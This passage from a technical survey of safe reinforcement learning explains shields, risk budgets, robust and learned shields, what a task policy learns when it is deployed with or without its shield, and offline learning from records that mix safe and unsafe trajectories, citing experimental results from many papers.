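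The risk calculation doesn't prevent this, even though it covers the whole future, because it assumes that the robot behaves as safely as possible after the current action. Suppose a shortcut has a 0.1% chance of a fall each time, and the normal route has none. At every step, the shield calculates a risk of 0.1% for the shortcut because it assumes the robot will keep to the normal route afterwards, but the robot can take the shortcut again at the next step.

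A threshold of zero avoids the problem because the shield allows only actions with zero risk, so the total risk stays at zero. In a noisy environment, however, it may block almost every action. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) examines a common compromise that blocks an action if it raises the risk by more than a fixed factor. In the paper's counterexample, this shield allows two consecutive actions that together push the risk above the run's 10% limit.

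They also prove that, for limits above zero, no shield can always enforce the limit without interfering with some policy that was already safe. Suppose a fair coin sends a robot to one of two rooms, each with a harmless lever and one that destroys the robot, and the limit on the chance of destruction is 50%. A policy that pulls the dangerous lever in only one of the rooms meets the limit, whichever room it is. A shield that never interferes with such policies has to allow the dangerous lever in both rooms, so it also allows a policy that pulls it in both and always destroys the robot. The shield cannot block only that policy, because it observes only the room the robot enters and has no information about what the policy would have done in the other.

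A shield can guard against this by assuming the worst about the other room. Heck and colleagues found that, in practice, this pessimistic shield allowed the same actions as one with a threshold of zero. A shield that assumes the best blocks only a few clearly dangerous actions, but does not guarantee that the limit is met. They also developed a shield that does guarantee this and gradually allows more policies, but it can require a large record of past states and actions.

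### Keeping a risk budget

A shield can enforce a limit on the whole run by tracking how much risk remains. Let $y$ be the probability of failure still allowed from the current state, starting at the limit for the run. The shield allows an action only if every possible next state can receive its own budget $y(s')$ such that

$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,y(s')\;\le\;y,\qquad V(s')\le y(s')\le 1 .$$

A forbidden state has $V=1$, so every run that fails by reaching one ends with a budget of 1. Since the average budget never rises from one step to the next, the share of runs that fail cannot exceed the starting budget. The lower limit $V(s')$ ensures that the robot always has an allowed action.

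With a limit of 0.01 for the run, the robot's first shortcut reduces the budget to about 0.009. After ten shortcuts, only 0.00005 is left, less than the 0.001 that another shortcut would use. The robot must then take the normal route for the rest of the run, and its total risk is just under 1%. The per-step threshold of 0.01 would have let it take the shortcut all 1,000 times.

Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, apply a similar budget to expected cost. Their algorithm, ProSh, needs no model. A neural network called a critic estimates $Q(s,a)$, the lowest expected cost achievable after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Ignoring discounting, the budget after an action is

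$$x'=y-Q(s,a)+\min_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $y$ is now the part of the budget assigned to that action. ProSh includes the remaining budget in the state, so the task policy can become more cautious as it shrinks.

This deduction closes the gap in SOOPER's proof. In the earlier example, the budget was 10 and an action had a 10% chance of causing damage with a cost of 90. Under ProSh's rule, with an accurate critic, the first try uses 9 units of the budget even if it causes no damage. That leaves 1 unit, so the shield allows a second try with a probability of at most 1/9.

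ProSh adjusts the probabilities of actions instead of banning them. When the expected cost of the task policy's proposals exceeds the remaining budget, the shield mixes in the action that the critic rates safest until the expected cost fits. For example, the delivery van can drive fast at a cost of 50 or slowly at no cost, and its budget is 25. If the task policy always proposes driving fast, the shield replaces half of those proposals with driving slowly, which produces the 50/50 mix that the simple primal-dual method never converged to.

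The guarantee is only as good as the critic. If $\Delta$ is the critic's largest error for any state and action, the expected discounted cost is at most

$$d+\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, a critic error of 0.05 adds 10 to the bound, which equals the budget in four of the six tasks used to test ProSh. An untrained critic may have a much larger error, so the guarantee is weakest at the start of training. The proof that shielding need not reduce reward once the critic is accurate applies only to deterministic environments.

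ProSh did better than the bound would suggest in tests with three runs on each of six Safety Gymnasium tasks. On the two tasks with a speed limit, it stayed within the budget throughout training. On two circling tasks, it did so after a short initial period. On two tasks that required reaching a goal around hazards, its average cost was within the budget, but the spread between runs extended above it. PPO-Saute, which also tracks the remaining budget, was the only method that stayed safe on both goal tasks, but it earned very little reward.

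### Shields for uncertain models

The main objection to shields is that they need a model of the environment's transition probabilities, which are usually unknown in practice. An engineer can estimate these probabilities from data, but a shield that treats the estimates as exact can fail. For example, if a robot slips on a floor tile 5% of the time, there is a 60% chance that it won't slip in ten tries, and the estimated risk would then be zero.

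*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a range for each probability, whereas the earlier shield in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) required exact values. The ranges are Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard type of confidence interval for proportions. All the ranges must be correct at once with 95% confidence, so each one needs a much higher confidence level. The table gives the upper limit on the probability of a slip that has never occurred in the data.

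| Tries without a slip | 95% confidence for one probability | 95% confidence for 1,000 probabilities jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 1.1% |
| 20,000 | 0.018% | 0.053% |

The shield calculates each action's risk using the worst-case probabilities within the ranges and enforces a limit on risk over the whole run. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield is sound, meaning that every policy it allows meets the limit for every set of probabilities in the ranges. They also prove that if the ranges contain the true probabilities, which they do with 95% confidence, the limit holds on the real system during training and afterwards.

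The shield is also optimal, meaning that for every policy that meets the limit in the worst case, it allows one that earns at least as much reward. This result is exact if the computed worst-case risks are exact, and approximate otherwise. It requires that the simplified model never merges two histories that differ in reality.

Optimality here does not contradict the proof by Heck and colleagues because, unlike in their setting, the learner decides in advance how to divide its budget among the possible next states. In the example with two rooms, it can assign a budget of 1 to the first room and 0 to the second, which averages 0.5. The shield then allows the dangerous lever only in the first room.

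The experiments covered two versions each of three small environments, including Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples for every action in every state. Wherever a robust shield could be built, the policies met the required safety level, and their reward rose as more samples narrowed the ranges. Policies trained with shields based on single estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. In a slippery version of Pacman, small samples left the ranges so wide that no policy could meet the safety level in the worst case, so no robust shield could be built. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, and a policy that fails in 5% of episodes has a 46% chance of completing all 15 without a failure.

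The method needs a lot of data. A grid with 400 squares and four actions would need 32 million samples at the highest rate, including samples of the most dangerous actions. The experiments took these samples from a simulator. As in Castellano and colleagues' search for unsafe actions, harmless samples alone are not enough to show that an action is safe. The designer must also know which transitions are possible, or the lowest probability that a possible transition can have.

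### Learning a shield from failures

A learner without a simulator can build a shield from its own mistakes. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, add a table of catastrophic state-action pairs to PPO. Their algorithm, ShieldPPO, records each pair the first time it proves catastrophic and never allows it again. The table starts empty, so the only guarantee is that no catastrophic mistake happens twice. If an environment has 50 catastrophic pairs, the learner can make up to 50 such mistakes before the shield is complete.

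This method assumes that the learner finds out immediately which action caused the damage, even when the damage is delayed. Shperberg and colleagues suggest identifying that action by running a simulator backwards or asking accident investigators. The method also requires a finite number of states, because a robot with continuous position and speed almost never returns to exactly the same state.

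The test of ShieldPPO used a grid where about 94% of episodes contained no lava, but lava could appear in some $2\times10^{25}$ different arrangements. ShieldPPO was the only method that reliably learned the best route. Every other method repeated a mistake within the first 200 episodes. Two versions of a risk-averse method made fewer mistakes overall, but only because they almost never moved. When ten agents shared one table, they learned about ten times faster than with separate tables and made fewer mistakes as a group. Sharing would suit a fleet of cars, but with so many possible arrangements, agents that never repeat a mistake can still make a great many new ones.

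### Updating the shield during training

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The learner records what happens during training and recalculates the shield from these records every 1,000 episodes. The shield blocks an action if the estimated chance of a violation within the next 100 steps exceeds 5%, even with the safest behaviour afterwards. If no action passes this test, the shield allows every action whose estimated risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

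For the first 1,000 episodes, the shield has no data and nearly every action seems unsafe, so it relies mostly on its fallback rule, which blocks nothing if all the actions look equally bad. A cautious shield can also block unfamiliar actions along with dangerous ones and never get the data to tell them apart. To avoid this, the learner takes a random, unshielded action 5% of the time, or five times on average in a 100-step episode.

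There is therefore no guaranteed limit on violations during training. The default method for estimating probabilities also has no guarantee for finite data. An alternative with such a guarantee needed more data and sometimes failed to produce precise enough estimates.

In most of the five test environments, the learned shield led to about as many violations during training as an exact shield calculated from the true probabilities. The biggest improvement was on a task where the agent had to collect rewards near a gravity well. The final policy crashed in 99.2% of episodes without a shield, 4.5% with the exact shield and about 4% with the learned one. Average reward fell from 30.4 without a shield to 19.9 with the exact shield and 8.3 with the learned one. On an aircraft task, the final policy with the learned shield was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% threshold. Updating the shield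 more often, every 250 episodes, raised this to 12.9%.

The length of the shield's lookahead can matter even more. In the crossroads task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a riskier but more rewarding one, then follows it for 100 steps.

| Lookahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity well: reward | Gravity well: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 9.6 | 40.1% | 24.6 | 47.1% |
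| 75 steps | 9.6 | 40.1% | 13.6 | 6.9% |
| 100 steps | 5.1 | 0% | 8.3 | 4.0% |
| 200 steps | 5.1 | 0% | 1.2 | 1.5% |

With a lookahead of 75 steps, the shield did not stop the agent from choosing the dangerous road. A designer choosing the lookahead therefore has to know how long a danger can take to appear.

### Starting with safety rules or a safe region

A designer may know which single actions are dangerous without a model of their later effects. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) start with rules that give the probability that the next action is safe. The agent chooses between options, which are routines lasting several steps, such as driving to the next intersection. A critic learns the probability that the whole option will finish safely. If an option takes 20 steps and each is 99% safe, the option has only about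 an 82% chance of finishing safely.

This shield multiplies the probability of choosing each option by the option's estimated safety, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It has no threshold below which an option is blocked. If the task policy is equally likely to choose an option that is 99% safe and one that is 50% safe, the executed policy still picks the more dangerous one about a third of the time. The method reduces risk but doesn't guarantee a limit on it.

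In a simulated city with a military zone and pedestrians during school hours, learning the critic during training reduced violations by 87% compared with unshielded options and by 83% compared with a Lagrangian method. Training the critic beforehand brought violations close to zero, but collecting its data on a real machine could also cause violations. The rules were correct and the sensors noise-free, so the results do not show how well the shield would work with errors in either.

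Hashimoto and colleagues instead start with a small region already known to be safe. From each state in it, at least one known action keeps the system inside the region with high probability. The learner explores there and uses the data to propose a larger region. They then test the proposed region on fresh data, because a region chosen for looking safe in one dataset tends to look safer in that dataset than it is.

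They tested the method on a modified version of MountainCar, in which a car must build up momentum to climb a hill. For both learning algorithms they used, 9 of 30 training runs were free of violations without the shield, compared with all 30 when the shield was on. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 with one algorithm but fell to 20 with the other, probably because the shield restricted the aggressive driving that the hill requires. Thirty safe runs are encouraging, but they are also consistent with a true violation rate of nearly 10% of runs.

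## Deploying the policy with or without its shield

All 30 of Hashimoto and colleagues' shielded runs avoided violations, but that result applies to the executed policy, which is the task policy as corrected by the shield. A manufacturer may want to install the task policy alone because the shield may be too slow for the machine's computer, depend on planning that is practical only during training, or block useful actions. Whether the task policy is safe without the shield depends on what it learned while the shield was correcting it.

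### What the task policy learns behind a shield

In the earlier stairwell example, the shield sends the robot down the middle of the corridor whenever the learner proposes the edge. If a pass down the middle earns a reward of 8 and the algorithm credits it to the proposed action, the learner estimates a reward of 8 for both actions and can propose the edge on every pass without losing reward. If the shield is removed and the robot takes the edge on every pass, at a 2% risk of falling each time, it has an 87% chance of falling at least once in its first 100 passes.

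The outcome depends partly on which action the algorithm records, as Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig explain in *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024). On-policy algorithms such as PPO learn only from the current policy's own choices, so they have to record the proposed action, as in the example. Off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning can record the corrected action instead, as Hashimoto and colleagues do. The neural network then has no data on the edge and has to estimate its reward. If the estimate is above 8, the task policy proposes the edge.

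A third option is to penalise corrections. The learner's reward becomes

$$r(s,a_{\text{executed}})-\alpha\,\lVert a_{\text{proposed}}-a_{\text{executed}}\rVert^2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. Proposing the middle now beats proposing the edge, because it has the same result without the penalty. If the shield never changes a safe action, the same argument applies to every correction, so the best task policy would never need one. The incentive can be very weak, however. With $\alpha=1$, a correction of size 0.1 costs only 0.01, so a policy that relies on many small corrections loses little.

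Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight. The position limits were 5% smaller than the figure, so perfect tracking would have exceeded them. The highest possible total reward was 250.

| Training | Reward with the shield | Reward without it | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 82.8% |
| Shield, $\alpha=0.1$ | 213 | 11 | 0.23% |
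| Shield, $\alpha=1$ | 214 | 31 | 0.22% |
| Shield, $\alpha=10$ | 211 | 211 | 0.22% |
| Shield, $\alpha=100$ | 202 | 202 | 0.22% |

Every version of the task policy broke the limits without the shield, although larger penalties led to fewer violations. No version broke them in the final tests with the shield on. The few violations during shielded training occurred because the researchers let the shield exceed the limits slightly when it could find no fully safe correction. With a small penalty, the policy was almost useless without the shield. With $\alpha=10$, it flew just as well without the shield as with it, which might tempt an operator to remove the shield despite the violations.

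### A guarantee for training and deploying with the same shield

If the shield stays on, the task policy doesn't have to know what is dangerous. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with the shield on, such a policy can still lead to the best safe behaviour.

Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest set of states in which some policy can avoid failure forever, with probability one. It leaves out infeasible states. An action is safe in state $s$ if every possible next state is in $\Omega^*$, and $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of these actions. A perfect filter is a shield $\phi$ with two properties in every state of $\Omega^*$:

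- whatever action $a$ the task policy proposes, the executed action $\phi(s,a)$ is safe;
- if $a$ is already safe, then $\phi(s,a)=a$.

If a car is heading towards a wall, a perfect filter brakes only at the last moment when the car can still stop.

The theorem consists of three claims about training with such a filter. The first is that no trajectory leaves $\Omega^*$, whatever the learning algorithm does. This follows by induction, because the episode starts in $\Omega^*$ and each executed action leads to another state in $\Omega^*$.

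The second claim is that an algorithm proven to converge in ordinary environments also converges with the filter on. The filter can be treated as part of the environment, and the two together still have fixed transition probabilities and bounded rewards. The existing proof therefore applies if its other conditions, such as sufficient exploration, also hold.

The third claim concerns reward. If the task policy's expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible with the filter on, the executed policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy. The proof compares the best result from proposing any action through the filter with the best result from choosing directly among safe actions:

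$$\max_{a}\Bigl\{r(s,\phi(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[V(s')\mid s,\phi(s,a)\bigr]\Bigr\}=\max_{a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Bigl\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[V(s')\mid s,a\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

The two sides are equal because the filter outputs only safe actions, and the learner can make it output any safe action by proposing it. The equation holds for every estimate $V$ of future reward, so the two problems have the same optimal values.

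Recording the proposed action is harmful when the policy is deployed without its shield. In the stairwell example, an estimate of 8 for the edge is correct for a robot with its shield and wrong for one without it. The theorem's most important condition is therefore that the same filter stays on after training. The theorem guarantees nothing about the task policy alone, which may propose a fatal action at every step and still count as optimal.

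The other conditions are also strict. Every episode must start in $\Omega^*$, and the environment, the reward and the filter must not change over time. $\Omega^*$ must also be non-empty, which rules out systems where unbounded noise can push any state into failure. The first claim can still hold if the shield is more conservative than a perfect filter, but the executed policy is then only the best among those the shield allows.

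Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. Both used a fallback policy that had learned to avoid failure. One filter relied on a learned estimate of whether a state was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could come to a safe stop. The team trained the task policy five times on each of two tasks, for 100,000 steps on one and 150,000 on the other.

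The simulation-based filter had no violations in any run. The filter with the learned estimate had some, but fewer than CPO or an ordinary algorithm that ended each episode at the first violation. With either filter, the final reward was at least as high as with these alternatives. On the task of circling at speed inside a square wall, the car also learned much faster and earned a higher reward with the simulation-based filter, probably because it wasted less time on attempts that ended at the wall.

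These counts cover only the training of the task policy. The fallback policy had trained beforehand for two million steps, 13 to 20 times as long as the task policy. On a real machine, the filter would also have to simulate each action with an imperfect model.

### Learned shields

Calculating $\Omega^*$ exactly is practical only for systems with up to about six continuous state variables, so complex robots need learned approximations. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) train one neural network to predict the worst future harm from each action and another to correct the actions the task policy proposes. They apply the theorem to the ideal version of their method but note that the learned filter only approximates a perfect one, so the theorem does not guarantee that the deployed controller is safe.

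The approximation can still work well. In simulation, a humanoid robot with 29 joints had to walk without any part of its body entering protected areas. It succeeded in 99.95% of 4,096 trajectories (about two failures), compared with 80% for a policy trained without safety measures, and kept 97% of that policy's reward.

The task policy also needs to train with the shield it will use. When Zhang and colleagues left the shield out of the task policy's training on a circling task and used it only afterwards, the average reward fell from 19.2 to 9.0 and the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 98.4%.

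Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, found a larger effect in a simulated game between two four-legged robots. One robot tries to reach a line and the other tries to stop it. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Their method, S2C, trains a shield, then trains the task policies with it and keeps it on afterward. They also added the shield to four kinds of policy trained without it.

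| Training method | Wins without / with shield | Safe games without / with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 68% / 46% | 70% / 69% |
| Fixed penalty | 51% / 42% | 69% / 77% |
| CPO | 22% / 31% | 47% / 71% |
| Adjustable fine | 63% / 50% | 68% / 76% |
| S2C | – / 78% | – / 88% |

Adding the shield late made three of the four policies win less often. Wu and colleagues explain that such policies keep proposing unsafe actions in some states, so the shield interrupts them constantly. In a version of the game where both robots attack, the late shield improved safety more, raising the share of safe games by up to 22 percentage points, but changed win rates by no more than about 7 points.

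With the same shield, the share of safe games ranged from 69% to 88%, depending on the task policy. If the shield were perfect, the task policy would not affect safety. A safety rate measured with a learned shield is therefore evidence only about that combination of shield and task policy, and the combination needs to be tested again whenever the task policy changes.

### Switching the shield off

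Experiments from before 2023 tested how policies behave without their shields. In *ShieldNN*, Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated car to drive along a curved road with pedestrians standing on it. Their shield corrected only the steering. They tested each policy in 200 episodes with the shield on and 200 with it off.

| Training | Collisions, shield on | Collisions, shield off |
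|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians and shield | 0% | 44% |
| Pedestrians, no shield | 0% | 8.5% |
| Neither | 0.5% | 99.5% |

When deployed without the shield, the policy that had trained with it hit pedestrians about five times as often as the policy that had trained without it. The unshielded policy had learned from its own collisions, which occurred in roughly half to four-fifths of its training episodes, while the shielded policy had only three collisions in all of its training. Training on unsafe trajectories thus made the task policy safer when no shield was used.

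A learner can also lose its shield gradually. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, trained agents in six small grid worlds, keeping the shield on for the first 1,000 of 5,000 episodes. They then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell slowly to zero, and the agents kept training in both cases. The table gives the average number of violations, counting at most one per episode.

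| Shield | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

After the shield was suddenly removed, the agents broke the rules in about 47% of the remaining episodes, not far below the 63% for agents that never had a shield. Gradual removal worked much better. While the shield still blocks most of the dangerous actions an agent proposes, the few that get through bring a negative reward, so the agent experiences their consequences gradually.

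An agent whose shield is removed gradually learns about danger by committing some violations. Carr and colleagues suggest removing a shield when it is overly cautious and a violation would be unfortunate but not critical. They also note that a policy without a shield is easier to analyse with formal verification tools. Neither reason would justify gradual removal on a machine that could injure someone.

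### SAILR

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, present SAILR, an algorithm that protects the learner with a backup policy $\mu$ during training. The same training run is meant to return a task policy that is safe without $\mu$.

Let $\bar Q(s,a)$ be the estimated probability of failure if the machine takes action $a$ and then follows the backup policy, with later failures discounted. $\bar Q(s,\mu)$ is the risk of following the backup policy straight away. SAILR overrides an action if

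$$\bar Q(s,a)-\bar Q(s,\mu)>\eta .$$

Suppose the threshold $\eta$ is 0.02. If the backup policy has a 1% risk of failure and the proposed action would raise it to 4%, SAILR overrides the action. If the backup policy would fail 90% of the time, SAILR allows an action with a risk of 85%, so the learner can look for a way to recover that the backup policy doesn't have. The backup policy therefore has to be safe from the starting state but not from every state the learner might reach. This requirement is easier to satisfy than SOOPER's condition.

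After an override, the backup policy takes control of the machine, but in the learner's data the episode ends there with a reward of −1. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an override penalizes the learner and removes all later rewards. The best policy for this modified problem never triggers an override.

Let $\varepsilon$ be how far the learned policy falls short of the best total reward in the modified problem. Wagener and colleagues prove that, without any intervention, its discounted failure probability is at most

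$$\bar Q(s_0,\mu)+\frac{\sigma+\eta}{1-\gamma}+\varepsilon ,$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state and $\sigma$ allows for errors in $\bar Q$. The task policy is thus almost as safe as the backup policy if the other two terms are small.

The first two terms limit the risk with the shield on. The last one is the price of removing it. Until the first override, the machine behaves identically with and without the shield, so removal can add at most the probability that an override would have happened:

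$$\text{risk without shield}\;\le\;\text{risk with shield}+\text{probability of an override}.$$

Each override lowers the learner's return by at least 1 compared with an allowed action, so a policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best has a discounted override probability of at most $\varepsilon$.

SAILR's guarantee after training therefore depends on overrides becoming rare, which requires a nearly optimal policy. With $\gamma=0.99$, the total reward can reach 100, and the learned policy must come within 0.01 of the best possible total to keep the added risk below 1%. Deep learning algorithms have no general guarantee of such accuracy. Raising the fine from 1 to 100 would relax the requirement to within 1, but would roughly double the paper's limit on the reward lost to the shield's restrictions. The threshold $\eta$ also loosens the bound, by up to 10 percentage points at $\eta=0.001$.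 At $\eta=0.01$, the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer provides a guarantee.

An operator can measure the override rate by fixing the task policy, running it with the shield on and counting the episodes that contain an override. This test is no more dangerous than normal shielded operation. If no overrides occur in 1,000 independent episodes, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%, so removing the shield would add at most 0.3 percentage points to the risk per episode under the same conditions.

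In simulated tests, SAILR had far fewer violations during training than CPO and other constrained methods. In one task, a two-legged robot called the half-cheetah had to run fast while keeping one part of its body within a height range. One version of SAILR used a simple rule that overrode an action if the predicted height after it was too close to the limit. This rule prevented every violation in training, but the resulting task policy was consistently unsafe without it. Versions that planned several steps ahead produced task policies that were consistently safe without intervention.

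According to Wagener and colleagues, the likely reason is that the simple rule left the robot with no allowed action in some states. Once the robot reaches such a state, it cannot avoid the penalty, so a policy may score higher by collecting reward on the way and incurring the penalty at the end. SAILR's rule avoids this because every state has at least one action that is no riskier than the backup policy.

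### Changed conditions

A low override rate holds only for the conditions of the test. When Ferlez and colleagues moved the pedestrians by random distances, the collision rate without the shield rose from 8.5% to 34% for the policy trained without the shield, and from 44% to 60% for the policy trained with it. With the shield on, both policies still had no collisions.

Making a task longer can be enough to cause failure. For example, a cart might balance a pole but drift one centimetre to the right at every step. If it starts three metres from the end of its track, it passes every 200-step test but runs off at step 300. If the shield needs to act only near the end of the track, it would never intervene in those tests, so the override rate would not reveal the problem. A perfect filter would still stop the cart in time, because its definition of safety has no time limit.

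A shield can increase risks it doesn't cover. The one in *ShieldNN* covered pedestrians but not the edges of the road. By the end of training, the car with the shield was hitting the kerb in 30% of episodes, compared with 8% without it, because steering away from people often meant steering off the road.

A shield may also rest on an assumption that the real machine violates. For their tests on a real drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured prediction errors of up to 0.127 but designed the shield for errors of up to 0.052, because they treated the largest as outliers. The policies trained in a simulator with added noise and varying dynamics. At $\alpha=1$, 6.3% of training steps broke the limits, compared with 0.22% in the earlier simulation. The task was different and the added noise played a part, so the lower error limit may explain only some of the increase.

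Opponents can create conditions that training did not include. When Wu and colleagues had their shielded robot play against a person, it avoided violations in eight of ten games as the attacker and nine of ten as the defender. The samples are small, but these results fall far short of the certainty of the theorem.

A hard push can move a robot out of $\Omega^*$, where no action is safe and a perfect filter is undefined. The shield in *FAITH* then steers towards the action with the least predicted harm. In simulation, the pushed humanoid stayed out of the protected area in 85% of trials, compared with 22% for the policy trained without safety measures. When the push was too strong, the humanoid gave up its balance and fell away from the area. A real humanoid also fell away from boxes that stood in for a person, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often this works on hardware.

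## Learning from records that mix safe and unsafe trajectories

The learners described so far had to act on a real machine or in a simulator. A hospital, a carmaker or a factory may instead have years of records of what doctors, drivers or older controllers did. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset of such records without taking new actions, so training itself adds no harm.

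The safety of the finished policy is much less certain. A learner that interacts with its environment soon discovers when an action it judged safe is unsafe, but in offline learning nothing corrects that mistake before deployment. The behaviour policy, which produced the records, is often unknown and may combine the behaviour of many people and programs.

### Coverage

Coverage is how well a dataset represents the states and actions that the learned policy will visit. A large dataset can still cover a particular policy badly. Suppose the robot in the stairwell example has 10,000 recorded passes, 9,900 down the middle and 100 along the edge. The middle passes include five falls. The edge is far more dangerous, with a 2% risk of a fall per pass, but there is a 13% chance that none of its 100 passes ended in a fall. If none did, a learner that relies only on the recorded fall rates would estimate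 the edge's risk as zero and choose the more dangerous route.

A pessimistic learner assumes the highest risk consistent with the data. The edge had no falls in 100 passes, so the upper 95% confidence limit on its risk is 3%. The middle had five falls in 9,900 passes, which puts its upper limit at about 0.1%. If the maximum allowed risk is 1%, only the middle is acceptable. For a route that nobody has taken, the upper limit is 100%.

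The test that OptPess-LP applies to whole policies during training also works for recorded data. If every policy's pessimistic cost is at least its true cost, any policy whose pessimistic cost is within the budget is safe. This holds regardless of the data's coverage or how many of the recorded trajectories were unsafe. Poor coverage reduces the reward instead, because a policy that visits unfamiliar states has a high pessimistic cost and fails the test even if it is safe. In the worst case, every policy fails and the learner cannot return a policy.

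For a problem with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the allowance for error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is how often a state and action appear together in the data. Let $p_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its time that the policy spends on such a pair, and $p_\beta(s,a)$ the pair's share of the $n$ recorded steps. Apart from constants, the policy's average allowance is

$$\sum_{s,a}\frac{p_\pi(s,a)}{\sqrt{n\,p_\beta(s,a)}}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{C\,SA}{n}},\qquad C=\max_{s,a}\frac{p_\pi(s,a)}{p_\beta(s,a)} .$$

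If a policy spends half its time on a manoeuvre that makes up 0.5% of the records, $C$ is at least 100. Achieving the same bound then takes at least 100 times as much data as it would for a policy that behaves like the records. If the policy does something that never appears in the records, $C$ is infinite. Partial coverage is enough for a pessimistic learner if $C$ is moderate for one good policy that stays clearly within the budget.

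A neural network's estimate of an action's hazard is not provably at least as high as the true hazard. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) train two networks to predict each action's hazard and use the higher prediction. This makes an underestimate less likely, but both networks can be wrong about an action that is absent from their training data.

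Unrecorded actions are a particular problem because the learner judges a state by the safest action available there, so it tends to pick the action whose risk it underestimates most. Suppose 20 actions each carry a 10% risk, and the learner's estimates are spread evenly between 5% and 15%. The lowest estimate will be about 5.5% on average. Keswani and colleagues avoid this by restricting the search to actions represented in the dataset.

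Poor coverage in the training data can lead a robot to act unsafely. Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *FOSP*, trained a real robot arm on recorded data to reach a target without hitting obstacles, then tested it with obstacles and targets that were not in the data. The arm hit an obstacle in 50% to 60% of the 20 tests on each of three tasks. After some further training on the robot itself, the rate was still 20% to 30%.

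### Copying danger and locating it

A learner that imitates unsafe trajectories copies their unsafe behavior, but a learner that uses them to learn costs finds out where behavior becomes unsafe.

The simplest form of imitation is behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict the recorded action in each state. If the recorded drivers speed on 30% of trips, their clone will speed on roughly 30% too. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, cloned the complete datasets for 15 simulated tasks, and the resulting policies stayed within budget on two. When they cloned only the trajectories within budget, the policies stayed within budget on 12.

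Deleting unsafe trajectories can also reduce reward. Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, made the same comparison on 38 tasks. They report normalised cost, which is the cost divided by the budget, so the limit is 1. On their simulated driving tasks, deleting the unsafe trajectories lowered the clones' average normalised cost from 2.06 to 0.58, but it also lowered their normalised reward from 0.42 to 0.18.

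A learner that estimates costs needs some unsafe trajectories in its data. If every recorded cost is zero, a network that predicts zero everywhere fits the data perfectly. The cost budget then never constrains the policy, so training can steer it toward high predicted reward in situations the records don't cover.

These two effects help explain some older experiments that seem to conflict. Cao and colleagues varied the proportions of safe and unsafe data on a simulated navigation task. Mostly safe data produced an aggressive policy with high rewards and frequent violations, while mostly unsafe data produced an overly cautious one. Their method learns a model that predicts future states and costs, and trains the policy largely on those predictions. They attribute both failures to the model predicting costs badly when the data are unbalanced.

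Gong and colleagues used unsafe trajectories as examples of what not to do. Their method, TraC, sorts the dataset into desirable trajectories, which are safe and earn high rewards, and undesirable ones, which are unsafe or earn low rewards. It then trains the policy to make the actions in the desirable group more likely and those in the undesirable group less likely. On three tasks, training with both groups worked best. Training only on desirable trajectories gave high rewards and fairly low safety costs, while training only on undesirable ones gave very low rewards and, on one task with a four-legged robot, very high safety costs. A policy that learns only what to avoid has no example of what to do instead, and may make mistakes that are not in the data.

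TraC also uses the unsafe records to train its starting policy, which imitates the whole dataset. Starting from this policy keeps the learned policy close to behaviour found in the data. Without that starting point, the average normalised cost on eight tasks rose from 0.52 to 2.71.

Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *SAFER*, found a hidden danger in learning only from good examples. They studied PARROT, an earlier method that learns from demonstrations which actions are useful and gives a new learner a head start by making those actions likely. Trained without unsafe data, PARROT also rated many unsafe actions as likely, because nothing in its training had lowered their probability. Their own method, SAFER, lowers it explicitly. For each state, it maximises

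$$\log p(a_{\text{safe}}\mid s)-\lambda\log p(a_{\text{unsafe}}\mid s),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly it discourages the unsafe action. It also summarises recent observations in an additional variable, which can represent things such as the position of an obstacle that is no longer in view.

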